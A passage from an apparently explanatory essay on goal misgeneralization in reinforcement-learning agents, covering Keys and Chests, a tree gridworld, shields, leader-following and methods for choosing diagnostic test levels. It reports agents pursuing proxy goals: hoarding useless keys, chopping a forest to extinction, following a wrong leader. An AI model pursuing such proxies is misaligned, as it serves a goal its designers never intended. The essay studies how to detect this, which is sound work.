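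Designers may not realize that they have left something unspecified. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses a similar problem in robots that learn from human demonstrations. People tend to be consistent about the features they care about, so a feature that varies widely between demonstrations may be one they ignored on purpose or one they never thought about. The robot asks them which it is and requests new demonstrations focused on that feature. A tester could similarly list the target's features that never varied independently in training and ask the designer about each one.

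The designer can then build the answer into the training. Feng and colleagues trained a model on examples that contained the phrase "Thanks for the question" but gave no rule for when to use it. After further training, the model used the phrase between 0% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. When they added a marker to each prompt that determined whether the phrase should appear, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. The equivalent for the maze agent would be to train it on levels that contain both a red line and a yellow gem and reward only the one the designer wants.

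## Keys and Chests: collecting keys that open nothing

The yellow-line agent learned one feature of its target and ignored another. An agent can also learn an instrumental proxy, meaning that it comes to pursue a useful step toward the target as an end in itself. In Keys and Chests, an agent moves through a maze and picks up any key it touches. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, it opens the chest and uses up the key. Only opening a chest earns a reward, so a key is worthless unless a chest is left to open.

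Matthew Barnett proposed the task in 2019, and Koch and colleagues built it by adapting the Procgen game Heist. They trained agents on levels with twice as many chests as keys and tested them on levels with twice as many keys as chests. Barnett expected that an agent trained with scarce keys could do well by seeking keys and opening whatever chests it came across.

In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, even though half of them could open nothing. Koch and colleagues suggest that it learned to value keys partly because picking up a key happens more often than opening a chest.

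The average return was also much lower than in the training levels. Detours alone probably don't explain this, because the training algorithm discounted rewards by only 0.1% per step, so a chest opened 100 steps late would still be worth about 90% as much. Many test episodes must have ended with chests unopened, unless the test levels had fewer chests that the agent could open.

Agents can misgeneralize on this task even when they see the whole maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who used the task to test regret-based training, rebuilt it on a grid that the agent sees in full. Agents trained by the standard method still misgeneralized when levels with many keys were rare in training. One reader of Barnett's proposal had thought misgeneralization would be more likely in an agent that sees only its immediate surroundings, reasoning that an agent with a full view can more easily learn to go to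 the nearest key and then the nearest chest.

### When a key becomes useless

Suppose a level has $c$ chests, and the agent has taken $t$ keys and opened $o$ chests. It holds $t-o$ keys, and $c-o$ chests are still closed. Another key is useless if the agent already holds one for every closed chest:

$$t-o\ge c-o\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad t\ge c$$

Every key after the first $c$ is therefore surplus. A training level with twice as many chests as keys has no surplus keys, so no graph of the training levels could show the agent collecting one. The tester needs levels with more keys than chests.

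An agent that takes several keys before opening a chest may still be pursuing the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a short detour for another key can help the agent open later chests sooner. That justification no longer applies once the agent has taken $c$ keys.

### Why position is not enough

This invented level is a corridor of nine squares, numbered from left to right. There are keys on squares 1 and 5 and a chest on square 9. The agent starts on square 6, and the episode ends when it opens the chest.

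A chest-seeking agent takes the key on square 5 and walks to the chest, which takes 5 steps. A key-seeking agent takes the key on square 5, then the one on square 1, and only then walks to the chest, which takes 13 steps.

Suppose the tester records only positions. The chest-seeking agent leaves square 6 twice, once to the left for the key and once to the right for the chest, so the graph gives each move a probability of 0.5. It predicts that in half of all episodes the agent walks straight to the chest and opens it without a key, which the rules don't allow. The predicted average episode length is still exactly 5 steps, because a chain fitted to complete episodes reproduces the average number of visits to each state. A correct average therefore doesn't prove that the states are adequate.

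The graph of the key-seeking agent is even more misleading. The agent leaves each of squares 2 to 6 once to the left and once to the right, so its graph looks like a random walk. A tester would suspect a capability failure, although every step had a purpose. Checking whether the previous square helps predict the next one would expose the problem.

The solution is to include in the state whatever part of the agent's history still matters. *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for a task with one key and one chest, using two numbers for the agent's position and a third for whether it has picked up the key. With several keys and chests, the state also needs to record which ones remain, and this determines how many keys the agent is holding.

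In the corridor, there are seven possible combinations of keys taken and chests opened. Multiplying by nine squares gives at most 63 states, of which 21 can actually occur. For $k$ keys and $c$ chests, the number of combinations is

$$M(k,c)=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\sum_{j=0}^{\min(i,c)}\binom{c}{j}$$

where $i$ is the number of keys taken and $j$ the number of chests opened. The agent can't open more chests than it has taken keys, which is why the second sum stops at $i$.

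| Keys | Chests | Combinations of particular keys and chests | Combinations if only the numbers matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 57 | 12 |
| 6 | 3 | 466 | 22 |
| 10 | 3 | 8,100 | 38 |

The last row matches the test levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, which have 13×13 squares, about a quarter of them walls. With roughly 127 open squares, one level has up to a million states. An exact graph for the mouse's largest mazes took only 337 runs of the network. A million runs may be feasible for one level, but repeating that for hundreds of levels would take a lot of compute.

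A smaller graph could record only how many keys the agent holds, how many keys are left in the maze and how many chests are still closed. That leaves 38 states for the largest level in the table. It loses the positions of the remaining objects, so its long-run predictions may be wrong, but it preserves the order in which the agent takes keys and opens chests.

### Different routes to the same ending

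When either agent in the corridor has taken the key on square 5, the chest and the other key are both four squares away. Distance therefore can't explain which one it chooses. Let $p$ be the probability that it goes to the chest first. The expected number of steps until it opens the chest is

$$1+4p+12(1-p)=13-8p$$

Suppose the chest-seeking agent has $p=0.95$ and the key-seeking agent has $p=0.10$. With a limit of 128 steps, as in the levels of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, and the same discount of 0.1% per step, the usual measures give these results:

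| Measure | Chest-seeking agent | Key-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of opening the chest | 1 | 1 |
| Expected discounted reward | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| Expected steps to the chest | 5.4 | 12.2 |
| Probability of taking the surplus key first | 0.05 | 0.90 |

Both agents always eventually open every chest, so the absorption probability for the intended goal doesn't reveal the fault. Their rewards also barely differ. Even an agent that always takes the surplus key loses only 0.008 in reward, so a tester who had chosen a margin of 0.01 would not count the level as distinguishing. The fault is visible only in the order of events and the time taken.

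The delay can become failure if deployment has a tighter step limit. With a limit of 10 steps, the chest-seeking agent would open the chest in 95% of episodes and the key-seeking agent in 10%.

In this level, the tester could also find the fault by checking whether the agent holds an unused key at the end. That wouldn't work if the episode continued after the last chest, because a chest-seeking agent might then go back and pick up the other key. It would end with the same inventory and open chest as a key-seeking agent, and only the order of their actions would differ.

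### Measuring the pursuit of surplus keys

If the graph records keys and chests but not positions, the agent can't return to a state after it takes a key or opens a chest. The graph's only loops are from a state to itself, so a search for recurrent classes finds only the states where the agent ends up. The probabilities at each branch are more useful. Once the agent has taken as many keys as there are chests, the tester can count how often it takes another key before opening the next chest.

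This rate needs a baseline because some surplus keys lie on the way to a chest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that all the keys in a level may lie on a shortest path through the chests. An agent with the intended goal would then collect every key without taking extra steps. The tester should count only the surplus keys that lengthen the agent's route.

Barnett suggested comparing the trained agent with two programmed agents, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible. For the chest-opening agent, Abdel Sadek and colleagues provide a method that tries every promising order of visiting keys and chests. With 10 keys and 3 chests, there are 720 ways to choose and order three keys, 6 ways to order the chests, and 5 ways to interleave them so that the agent always has a key when it needs one. A computer can check all 21,600 combinations using the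 shortest distances between objects.

With such a small discount per step, maximizing the reward is almost the same as minimizing the sum of the chests' opening times. An agent with the intended goal may therefore open the last chest a little later than it could, to reach the others earlier. On levels with several chests, the average opening time is a fairer measure than the opening time of the last chest.

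Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the proxy by the average number of keys the agent carried. If a level has only three chests, carrying more than three keys suggests the agent overvalues keys. The average is easy to calculate, but it would also be high for an agent that picked up several keys along its route and then got stuck. The branch probabilities distinguish these cases because getting stuck adds time but no more keys.

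A high rate of surplus keys still has several possible explanations:

- **The agent goes to the nearest object.** In a level with 10 keys and 3 chests, the nearest object will usually be a key. The tester can rule this out with levels like the corridor, where a key and a chest are equally far away, and with mirror images of them in case the agent simply prefers one direction. Koch and colleagues' report that their agent went out of its way for keys also counts against this explanation.
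- **The agent follows a fixed order, with keys first and chests afterward.** Such an agent would go straight to the chests once it had taken the last key. An agent that cares mainly about keys might wander or stop.
- **The agent values both keys and chests, but keys more.** It would sometimes choose a chest over a key if the chest were much closer. The tester can vary the two distances to estimate how strong the preference is.

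A level with keys and no chests would be another useful test. Every policy scores zero there, so the level is non-distinguishing, but the graph could still show the agent walking efficiently from key to key. This would establish that keys attract the agent, but not that it would delay opening a chest to collect them, since the level has no chests.

### The keys in the inventory display

Koch and colleagues also observed a failure that the task was not designed to produce. The game draws the agent's inventory in the top right corner of the image. The agent occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys drawn there and left the remaining chests closed.

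In a transition graph, the agent's paths would end near the top right of the maze, where it would stay until time ran out, holding keys while chests remained closed. This pattern would be easier to catch than the detours. Neither the intended goal nor the rules of the game explain this attractor. It also strengthens the case that the agent values keys for their own sake, because the agent already held keys for the chests it was ignoring.

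The agent probably had little reason to unlearn the habit during training. When chests are plentiful, it soon uses each key it finds, so the display would seldom show several keys while the maze contained none.

In a graph of positions alone, the attractor would look like that of the cheese-seeking mouse, and the tester might wrongly conclude that this agent had also learned to go to the upper right corner. Including the inventory in the state would show whether the agent goes there only when it holds keys. The tester could then display the inventory in a different corner, changing nothing else, and see whether the attractor moves with it.

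Hiding the display would be a less reliable test. Koch and colleagues' agent has no memory, so it may need the display to know whether it can open a chest. *An Investigation into the Open World Survival Game Crafter* found that memoryless agents in another game could unlock almost all of its achievements by relying on the inventory display. If an agent stopped visiting the corner after the display was hidden, it might be because the display no longer distracted it or because it could no longer tell whether it had keys.

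Koch and colleagues don't say how often the agent chased the displayed keys. If it did so in one episode in 50, a tester who ran 100 episodes would have a 13% chance of never seeing it.

### Choosing keys when there are no locks

Researchers later used the original Heist to study how an agent chooses among several targets. The agent must reach a gem, and up to three locked doors may block the way. It always has to collect the blue key first, then the green, then the red. No channel in the researchers' network specialized in one kind of object.

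The researchers then removed the locks and put the three keys and the gem in separate arms of a cross-shaped maze. The agent could have walked straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first about 93% of the time. The objects' positions varied from trial to trial, so a preference for one arm can't explain this result. The agent still followed the order that the locks had required.

Adding the same number to all of the activity in one layer of the network changed the agent's target. With the right number, the agent went to the green key first 94% of the time. Subtracting a number made it choose the red key more often, but never in more than 52% of trials. The proposed explanation is that the network's activity rises as the agent collects objects, so adding a positive number makes the activity resemble that of a later stage of the game, when the green key would be next.

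If this explanation is right, the agent chooses its next target based on how far the game seems to have progressed. A graph that omits the remaining objects would then average over different preferences. The evidence comes from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, so it may not apply to Koch and colleagues' agent.

For levels without locks, the best graph measure is the share of episodes in which the agent reaches each object first, as in the mazes with two objects. The final state would be uninformative if the agent eventually reached the gem anyway.

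The time an agent takes to reach its goal can also fail to reveal an attraction to useless keys. Arghal and colleagues gave their language-model agent grids with two equally short paths to the goal, one with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to the key would have done so about half the time, if the paths were otherwise equally attractive. The agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without the key. With about 100 runs of each kind, chance could easily explain that difference. Taking the key added no steps, so only the choice of path could reveal the attraction.

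## Tree harvesting, shields and following a leader in long-running worlds

The key-hoarding agent's fault shows within one episode, but some faults appear only when an agent runs for much longer or when its partner changes. Shah and colleagues describe three such agents. One cuts down trees faster than they grow back, one keeps collecting shields after the monsters have gone, and one follows a leader that goes the wrong way. They call only the leader-following world procedurally generated, and the other two are ordinary gridworlds.

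### Cutting trees until none are left

The tree gridworld never resets. The agent earns a reward for chopping trees and keeps learning as it acts. New trees appear more often when more trees are standing, so the best long-run policy leaves enough standing for the forest to regrow. The agent instead learned to chop as fast as possible and wiped the trees out. They eventually grew back, and the agent recovered.

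The tree-harvesting case has no separate deployment phase. *more examples of goal misgeneralization*, a post by members of the team, argues that none is needed, because the agent's current behavior can be treated as the test and all its earlier experience as training. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always got it more wood in the long run, because it couldn't chop fast enough to reduce later harvests. "Chop as fast as possible" and "get the most wood in the long run" called for different behavior only once the agent was skilled.

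An empty grid is an absorbing state only if the minimum regrowth rate is zero, in which case the agent could never earn another reward. Shah and colleagues never let the rate fall below $10^{-6}$, so the trees can grow back. If that rate is the chance per step of a tree appearing anywhere on the grid, the first new tree takes a million steps on average to appear, which makes the empty grid nearly absorbing.

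### The number of trees as a birth-death chain

A birth-death chain is a Markov chain whose state is a count that changes by at most one per step. Let $b_n$ be the chance that a tree grows when $n$ are standing, and $d_n$ the chance that the agent chops one. Over a long run, the count must rise from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls back, so the long-run share of time $\pi_n$ with $n$ trees satisfies

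$$\pi_n b_n=\pi_{n+1}d_{n+1}$$

These shares form the stationary distribution.

In this invented version, the grid has room for ten trees. When $n$ trees are standing, the growth probability is $0.02n$ for $n$ from one to nine, $10^{-6}$ when $n$ is zero, and zero when the grid is full. An early, clumsy agent chops a tree with probability 0.01 per step whenever any are standing. A skilled agent does so with probability 0.2. A restrained agent is just as skilled but chops only when more than seven trees are standing.

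| | Early agent | Skilled agent | Restrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps from ten trees to none | 32 billion | 96 | never happens |
| Long-run share of time with no trees | 0.005% | over 99.99% | 0% |
| Trees chopped per million steps in the long run | 10,000 | about 1 | 128,000 |

The skilled agent chops 20 times as fast as the early one but ends up with almost nothing. How many trees the agent should leave depends on how they regrow. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) explains that in the standard fishery model, where crowding slows growth, the sustainable harvest is largest at half the maximum population. In the invented forest, growth keeps rising until the grid is nearly full, so the best agent leaves more than half the grid full.

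A graph estimated early would miss the collapse. If a tester logged 10,000 steps of the early agent, starting from a full grid, the tree count would stay at eight or more in about three in four such logs. More data wouldn't help much, because even the early agent's true chain predicts that the forest will last for billions of steps. That chain can't be used to predict what happens after the agent's behavior changes.

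The tester can still get a warning by treating tree growth and chopping separately. The tester can keep the growth probabilities, which the simulator supplies, and replace the agent's chopping rate with the fastest rate any agent could manage. If the forest then collapses within 96 steps, only the agent's lack of skill at chopping is preventing the collapse.

### Apple patches that never grow back

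Several multi-agent games have a truly absorbing version of the empty forest. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples that regrow faster when more are left in the same patch. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that a patch with one apple left will eventually refill, but an empty patch never will. Because each patch can be lost separately, a state graph that tracks only the total number of apples would hide important differences. Ten apples in one patch and none in the others is a much worse position than ten apples spread over all of them.

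The learning history also resembles the tree agent's. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) reports that selfish agents in a game of this type did well early in training. As they got better at picking apples, they emptied the patches earlier in each episode and the group's total reward fell.

This isn't good evidence of a wrong goal, though, because an agent that spares the last apple may lose it to another player. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a variant called HarvestPatch, in which restraint is rewarded only after a period of regrowth, and only if every player holds back. Agents that pursue exactly the reward they were given can therefore empty a patch together. The tree agent had no competitors, so this explanation doesn't apply to it.

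A late collapse can also simply be a failure of learning. *Jelly Bean World* (2020) reports that agents in a world without resets improved for about a million steps, then did worse and eventually got stuck, unable to collect any reward. The paper presents this as a shortcoming of current learning methods. To distinguish this kind of collapse from the tree agent's, a tester would check whether the agent was still acting efficiently just before its reward disappeared.

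The tree result needs independent replication. Andrews rebuilt the environment for a 2024 course project, *treechop reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralisation*, so that others could attempt it, but reported no result.

### When the stationary distribution is the right measure

The stationary distribution is useless in a maze that ends at the cheese, but in a world without resets or endings it answers the question a developer cares about, which is how the agent and its surroundings will spend most of their time. It also gives the average reward per step:

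$$\rho=\sum_i\pi_i\sum_j P_{ij}\,r_{ij}$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the reward for moving from state $i$ to state $j$. If the chain has several recurrent classes, each has its own stationary distribution, and the tester has to weight them by the probability of ending in each.

The deployment must also be much longer than the time the chain takes to settle. Suppose another agent in the invented forest chops with probability 0.05. The stationary distribution gives the empty grid a probability of 99.7%. But the agent takes about 33,000 steps on average to empty a full grid, so the chance of collapse in a deployment of 1,000 steps is about 3% at most. The tester should therefore use the probabilities after 1,000 steps for that deployment, though the stationary distribution would be right for one of ten million steps.

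### Shields after the monsters have gone

In the shield gridworld, the agent sees the whole grid. It gains 1 reward for each apple it collects and loses 1 each time a monster chasing it makes contact. If the agent is carrying a shield when a monster reaches it, the contact destroys the monster and uses up the shield, and the agent loses nothing.

Shah and colleagues trained one agent in 25-step episodes and another in 100-step episodes, then ran both for 200 steps. Both picked up shields early on. Once the monsters were gone, the agent trained in 100-step episodes collected apples almost exclusively, while the one trained in 25-step episodes kept collecting many shields.

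While monsters remain, a shield prevents the loss of a point and an apple earns one, so collecting either is reasonable. Once the last monster is gone, a shield is worth nothing. If, for illustration, the last monster disappears after 40 steps, a 25-step episode contains no monster-free steps, a 100-step episode contains 60 and a 200-step run contains 160. An agent trained on 25-step episodes would never experience the monster-free conditions that make up four fifths of a 200-step test.

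Now suppose new objects keep appearing and each agent picks one up every six steps. Suppose also that after the last monster, shields make up 45% of the first agent's pickups and 5% of the second's. Over 160 steps, the first agent collects about 12 shields and 15 apples, and the second collects about 1 shield and 25 apples. A tester who stopped at step 25 would see no difference between them.

The tester will miss the loop if the graph's states include the number of shields held. With no monsters left to use up shields, the agent never returns to an earlier state after picking one up, so the graph shows a steady drift toward more shields. The count matters only while there are monsters, so the tester can drop it from the state afterward. The graph then shows a recurrent loop in which the agent looks for an object, picks it up and looks for the next.

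The apple-collecting agent also loops, so a loop alone is not proof of misgeneralization. The tester should check how much of the loop earns reward. In the example, the average reward is about 0.09 per step for the first agent and 0.16 for the second. Some shields will lie on the way to an apple, so the tester should count only those the agent detours to reach, as with the surplus keys.

Some training programs end an episode when the agent repeats itself, which can keep loops out of the logs. In *PUZZLES* (2024), an agent solved 31.5% of puzzles when training episodes ended after more than ten visits to exactly the same state, compared with 25.2% without that rule. In a puzzle, such repetition usually means the agent is stuck. A tester looking for loops should switch off any such rule before logging.

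The shield result shows that the failure can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it would. The team chose the failure in advance and adjusted the game until they got it. In one early version, the agent learned to run away from the monsters and ignore the shields, so they made the monsters faster than the agent. Still, the case gives developers a test that takes very little work, since only the length of the run changes and the layout, objects and rules stay the same.

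### Following a leader around the wrong loop

The leader-following agent came from earlier work on imitation, and the team did nothing to provoke the failure. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's environment as a three-dimensional world with procedurally generated terrain, obstacles and colored spheres. The agent must visit the spheres in a particular cyclic order, or its reverse, but isn't told the order. It earns +1 for the first sphere and for each correct one after it. A wrong sphere earns -1, and the agent then continues as if that sphere were its first.

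With $n$ spheres, a randomly chosen order is correct with probability $2/(n-1)!$, which is 1 in 12 for five spheres. During training, a scripted expert visits the spheres in the correct order and disappears at random times. Following it is much easier than working out the order. The agents learned to follow the expert and to repeat its route after it had gone. In 1,000 trials, every correct lap the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

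In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though the agent could observe the negative rewards, and scored far worse than a random policy would.

Suppose there are five spheres, the correct order is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the anti-expert always skips one:

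| Sphere just visited | Next with the expert | Next with the anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| **Reward per sphere after the first** | **+1** | **−1** |

With the anti-expert, the agent visits the spheres in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and repeats this loop until the episode ends. The correct route is also a recurrent loop, and it has the same stationary distribution because each sphere gets a fifth of the visits in both. To tell the two routes apart, the tester has to look at the edges, which show which sphere follows which.

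If the states leave out the partner, even the edges are misleading. Suppose the tester pools equal numbers of episodes with the expert and the anti-expert. Each sphere then has two outgoing edges with probability 0.5, and the agent seems to choose at random. The pooled chain predicts that five moves in a row follow the correct order about 3% of the time. The actual rate is 50%, because the agent always follows the correct order with the expert and never does with the anti-expert. If the states include the partner's type, the graph splits into two separate loops of five states.

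Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* that a partner with a fixed policy can generally be treated as part of the environment. But the environment's state then has to include the partner's position and anything that determines where it goes next. A human partner, or one that is still learning, has no fixed policy, so the tester can't assume that a graph made with one partner applies to another.

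The state should also include the agent's memory. When the expert showed a wrong route and then vanished, Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent kept repeating it alone. Two agents in identical worlds, with no partner in sight, can therefore move to different spheres because of what they saw earlier. In an episode from an earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), the expert went the right way for 900 steps and then the wrong way, and the agent followed the expert throughout.

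### What the wrong loop says about the agent's goal

A score far below random is good evidence that the agent can navigate skillfully, because an incompetent agent would sometimes hit the right sphere by luck. It is harder to tell whether the agent's goal is to follow the leader or to visit the spheres correctly while trusting the leader too much. Continuing to follow the leader through a long run of penalties is evidence against the second explanation, at least if the agent can observe the penalties.

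The agent couldn't solve the task without an expert, but it could have stopped collecting penalties. Agents that Bhoopchand and colleagues trained without any expert learned to avoid the spheres altogether, which gives zero reward. It is less certain whether the case qualifies under Shah and colleagues' stricter definition, which requires an agent that could do the intended task after a little tuning.

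Bhoopchand and colleagues also leave open whether their agent remembers a path through space or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres when the expert disappears. An agent that remembers the order would go to the spheres' new positions, while one that remembers the path would go to their old ones. A graph that labels spheres and places separately would show which of these the agent does.

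### Later work on learning from a leader

The reward itself pushes agents toward the proxy. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) introduced the original two-dimensional version of the sphere task and used the penalty for wrong visits to discourage exploring alone and encourage following.

Bhoopchand and colleagues call their agent's behavior "objective misgeneralisation". They suggest training with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns when not to follow. Cook and colleagues' results support this indirectly. They trained agents beside an expert with adjustable accuracy, then had each new generation of agents learn from the previous one. In a task of memorizing digits, performance got worse when the training expert was too accurate, which they attribute to over-reliance on it. An expert that was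 too random did not help either. In a navigation task with a hidden order of goals, the best training expert was fairly accurate but imperfect. These experiments measured how well agents improved on their predecessors, but did not test whether they would abandon an anti-expert.

Agents don't always learn to follow an expert. In *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025), new agents did about equally well whether or not they could see an expert. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), simulated gridworld learners that observed an expert came to value states much as the expert did, and could then handle new reward locations without the expert. A tester therefore can't assume that an agent depends on a leader just because one was present in training.

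Small test worlds can also hide the problem. The 2022 paper proves that an agent can't learn to rely on an expert if it observes everything relevant to its reward, stores a separate value for every state, and earns rewards that the expert's behavior doesn't affect. The expert adds no information in such a world. A developer who tested a training method on a small, fully visible grid, where the whole graph is easy to compute, could get a reassuring result that doesn't carry over to the real environment.

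### When the agent is still learning

All the calculations so far assume that the agent's weights are fixed. If the weights change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_1$ and so on, every step has its own transition table, and the probabilities after $h$ steps come from a product of different matrices:

$$P_{\theta_0}P_{\theta_1}\cdots P_{\theta_{h-1}}$$

Such a process generally has no stationary distribution. Adding the weights and the rest of the learning algorithm's memory to the state would make the process a Markov chain again, but a network's exact weights almost never recur, so the tester would have no repeated states to count.

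Pooling the whole log gives misleading predictions. In the invented forest, suppose the early agent acts for 10,000 steps and the skilled agent then takes over with ten trees standing. The early agent chops about 100 trees, and the skilled one chops about 19 in its 96 steps, including some that grew during that time. The pooled chopping rate is only 0.012 per step. A chain with that rate predicts a nearly full forest when the last tree falls.

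The practical solution is to save copies of the agent during training, freeze each one and build a separate graph for it from the same starting states. Bhoopchand and colleagues tested saved copies of their agent on a fixed set of held-out tasks in much this way. Their measure compares the agent's score when the expert is present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), for the first half of the episode ($A_{\text{half}}$) and not at all ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the expert's own score $E$:

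$$\frac{A_{\text{full}}+A_{\text{half}}-2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

The score is about 0 for an agent that ignores the expert, about 0.75 for one that can only follow, and about 1 for one that also remembers the route. On a simple task, the training score rose to 0.75 and then toward 1. It later fell back toward 0 while the agent's reward kept increasing, because the agent had learned to find the correct order by trial and error. When the researchers made the tasks harder as the agent improved, it never became independent of the expert.

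Graphs of the same agent at different times could therefore show it wandering, following a leader, imitating from memory and exploring independently. Testing one checkpoint with an anti-expert is weak evidence of how the next will behave. Old tendencies may also persist after the agent's behavior changes, as they did when Brown and Young trained agents in mazes on one object after another.

A frozen copy shows what would happen if learning stopped at that point, so the tester also has to ask whether further learning could change the agent's behavior in time. The skilled agent destroys the invented forest in about 96 steps. To save the forest, it would have to learn restraint within those steps, while each tree it chops still earns a reward. Afterward, it might wait a million steps for the next tree, with no rewards to learn from.

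## Finding test levels when the proxy goal is unknown

For CoinRun, the mazes, and Keys and Chests, Langosco and colleagues built the levels that revealed misgeneralization around a proxy they already suspected the agent had learned. Two of these environments came from proposals designed to provoke a particular failure. Hubinger suggested the maze with a location proxy in 2019, and Barnett suggested the keys environment.

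A developer checking a new agent may not know which proxy goal to test for. A coin that is always at the end of the level is also next to a wall, far from the start and to the right of every monster, and the agent could have learned to seek any of these locations. The developer needs a way to choose test levels without knowing the proxy goal.

### Goals that training cannot tell apart

Watching the agent on training levels for longer won't show which goal it has. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) defines the training-compatible goal set as the set of reward functions for which the trained agent took the best available action in every state it visited during training. For CoinRun, this set includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level. The set is far larger than that, because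 an agent in a training level can never enter a test level. A reward function can therefore assign any values to the states of the test levels and still belong to the set.

The set contains the goals the agent could have learned, without showing which are more likely. Krakovna and Kramar assume in their proofs that training picks a goal from the set at random, which they acknowledge is a simplification. In practice, training favors proxies that are easy to learn, which is probably why the documented agents headed for walls and corners instead of arbitrary squares.

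In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies under every condition that training covers. They prove that a training method may produce an agent that misgeneralizes if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it outside those conditions, and if the method might produce any agent that is fully capable in training. The proof does not establish how likely this is.

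The same argument applies to transition graphs, which depend only on the agent's action probabilities and the rules of the game. If two goals have the same optimal policies on every training level, the set of graphs a perfect agent could produce on those levels is the same for both goals. Running more episodes would only give a more precise estimate of the same graph. In the 3×3 gridworld, for example, the robust and misgeneralizing policies had identical graphs until the goal moved. An imperfect agent's mistakes may hint at its goal, but a tester can't count on that.

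The graph can also reveal the proxy on a level where the score does not, as in the level with keys and no chests. If walls cut the cheese off completely, the level is non-distinguishing because every policy scores zero. But a mouse that still walks straight to the corner gives the tester a clue. Such a level is not ambiguous by Friedl and colleagues' definition.

### Learning a goal from chosen environments

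Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, has long faced the same problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) distinguishes harmless uncertainty about the reward function from a serious kind. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change behavior in any environment, so it doesn't matter which version is true. The serious kind, experimental unidentifiability, arises when two reward functions explain the observed behavior equally well but call for different behavior elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization can arise in the same way.

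In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a square y that lies along some of the shortest paths. A maze with different walls shows that the agent values y. Another maze shows that it prefers y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away.

An experimenter who can rewire the environment freely needs very few experiments. Amin and Singh's algorithm offers the agent choices between pairs of states and discards half of the candidates each time, so it could find the most valued of 169 squares in eight experiments. But this requires actions that jump between any two squares, and a maze tester can only move walls and objects. For that case, Amin and Singh propose choosing the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most remaining reward functions. They tested this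 on 10×10 grids with rewards of 0, 1 and 10. On average, the best method that used only one maze still misjudged at least one square's reward by more than 5.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents whose objective also rewards randomness in their choices. An observer can recover such an agent's reward, up to a constant, from its behavior in sufficiently different environments.

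These results assume that the agent pursues one fixed reward function well. That is doubtful for the mouse trained with cheese in a 5×5 region, which may pursue different goals in different situations. Even knowing the goal may not be enough to predict what an agent will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses treatments to maximize a known measure of success. Two different beliefs about how blood pressure affects the outcome fit all of its past choices, but they lead to opposite treatments for patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues derive a test for when past behavior rules out at least one choice in a new situation, and the test rules out neither treatment in this example.

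The closest precedent for choosing diagnostic levels is the method that Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed for learning a human expert's goals. The method keeps a probability for each candidate reward function $R$ and picks the environment $T$ that solves

$$\max_T\min_\pi\;\mathbb E_R\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^\pi_{R,T}\big]$$

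where $V^*_{R,T}$ is the highest expected reward that any policy could earn and $V^\pi_{R,T}$ is what policy $\pi$ earns. It chooses the environment where even the best compromise between the candidate goals would lose the most.

Suppose a tester assigns equal probability to the goals "cheese" and "corner", and reaching the right one earns a reward of 1. If the cheese is in the corner, one policy satisfies both goals and the expected loss is 0. If the cheese and the corner are at opposite ends of the maze and the agent has time to reach only one, every policy loses at least 0.5 on average, so the method picks that maze. The tester doesn't need to know which goal the agent has, but "corner" must be among the candidates. Observing a trained agent takes much less effort than observing a human expert, so a tester could use many more levels than Kleine Buening and colleagues had in mind.

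### Searching by regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a search that needs no candidate proxies, only the intended reward. It looks for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's own. For policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$,

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

where $V$ is the expected discounted reward. Without discounting, the agent in the T-shaped maze has a regret of 0.8 when the cheese is in the dead end, since it gets there with probability 0.2 and the best policy with probability 1.

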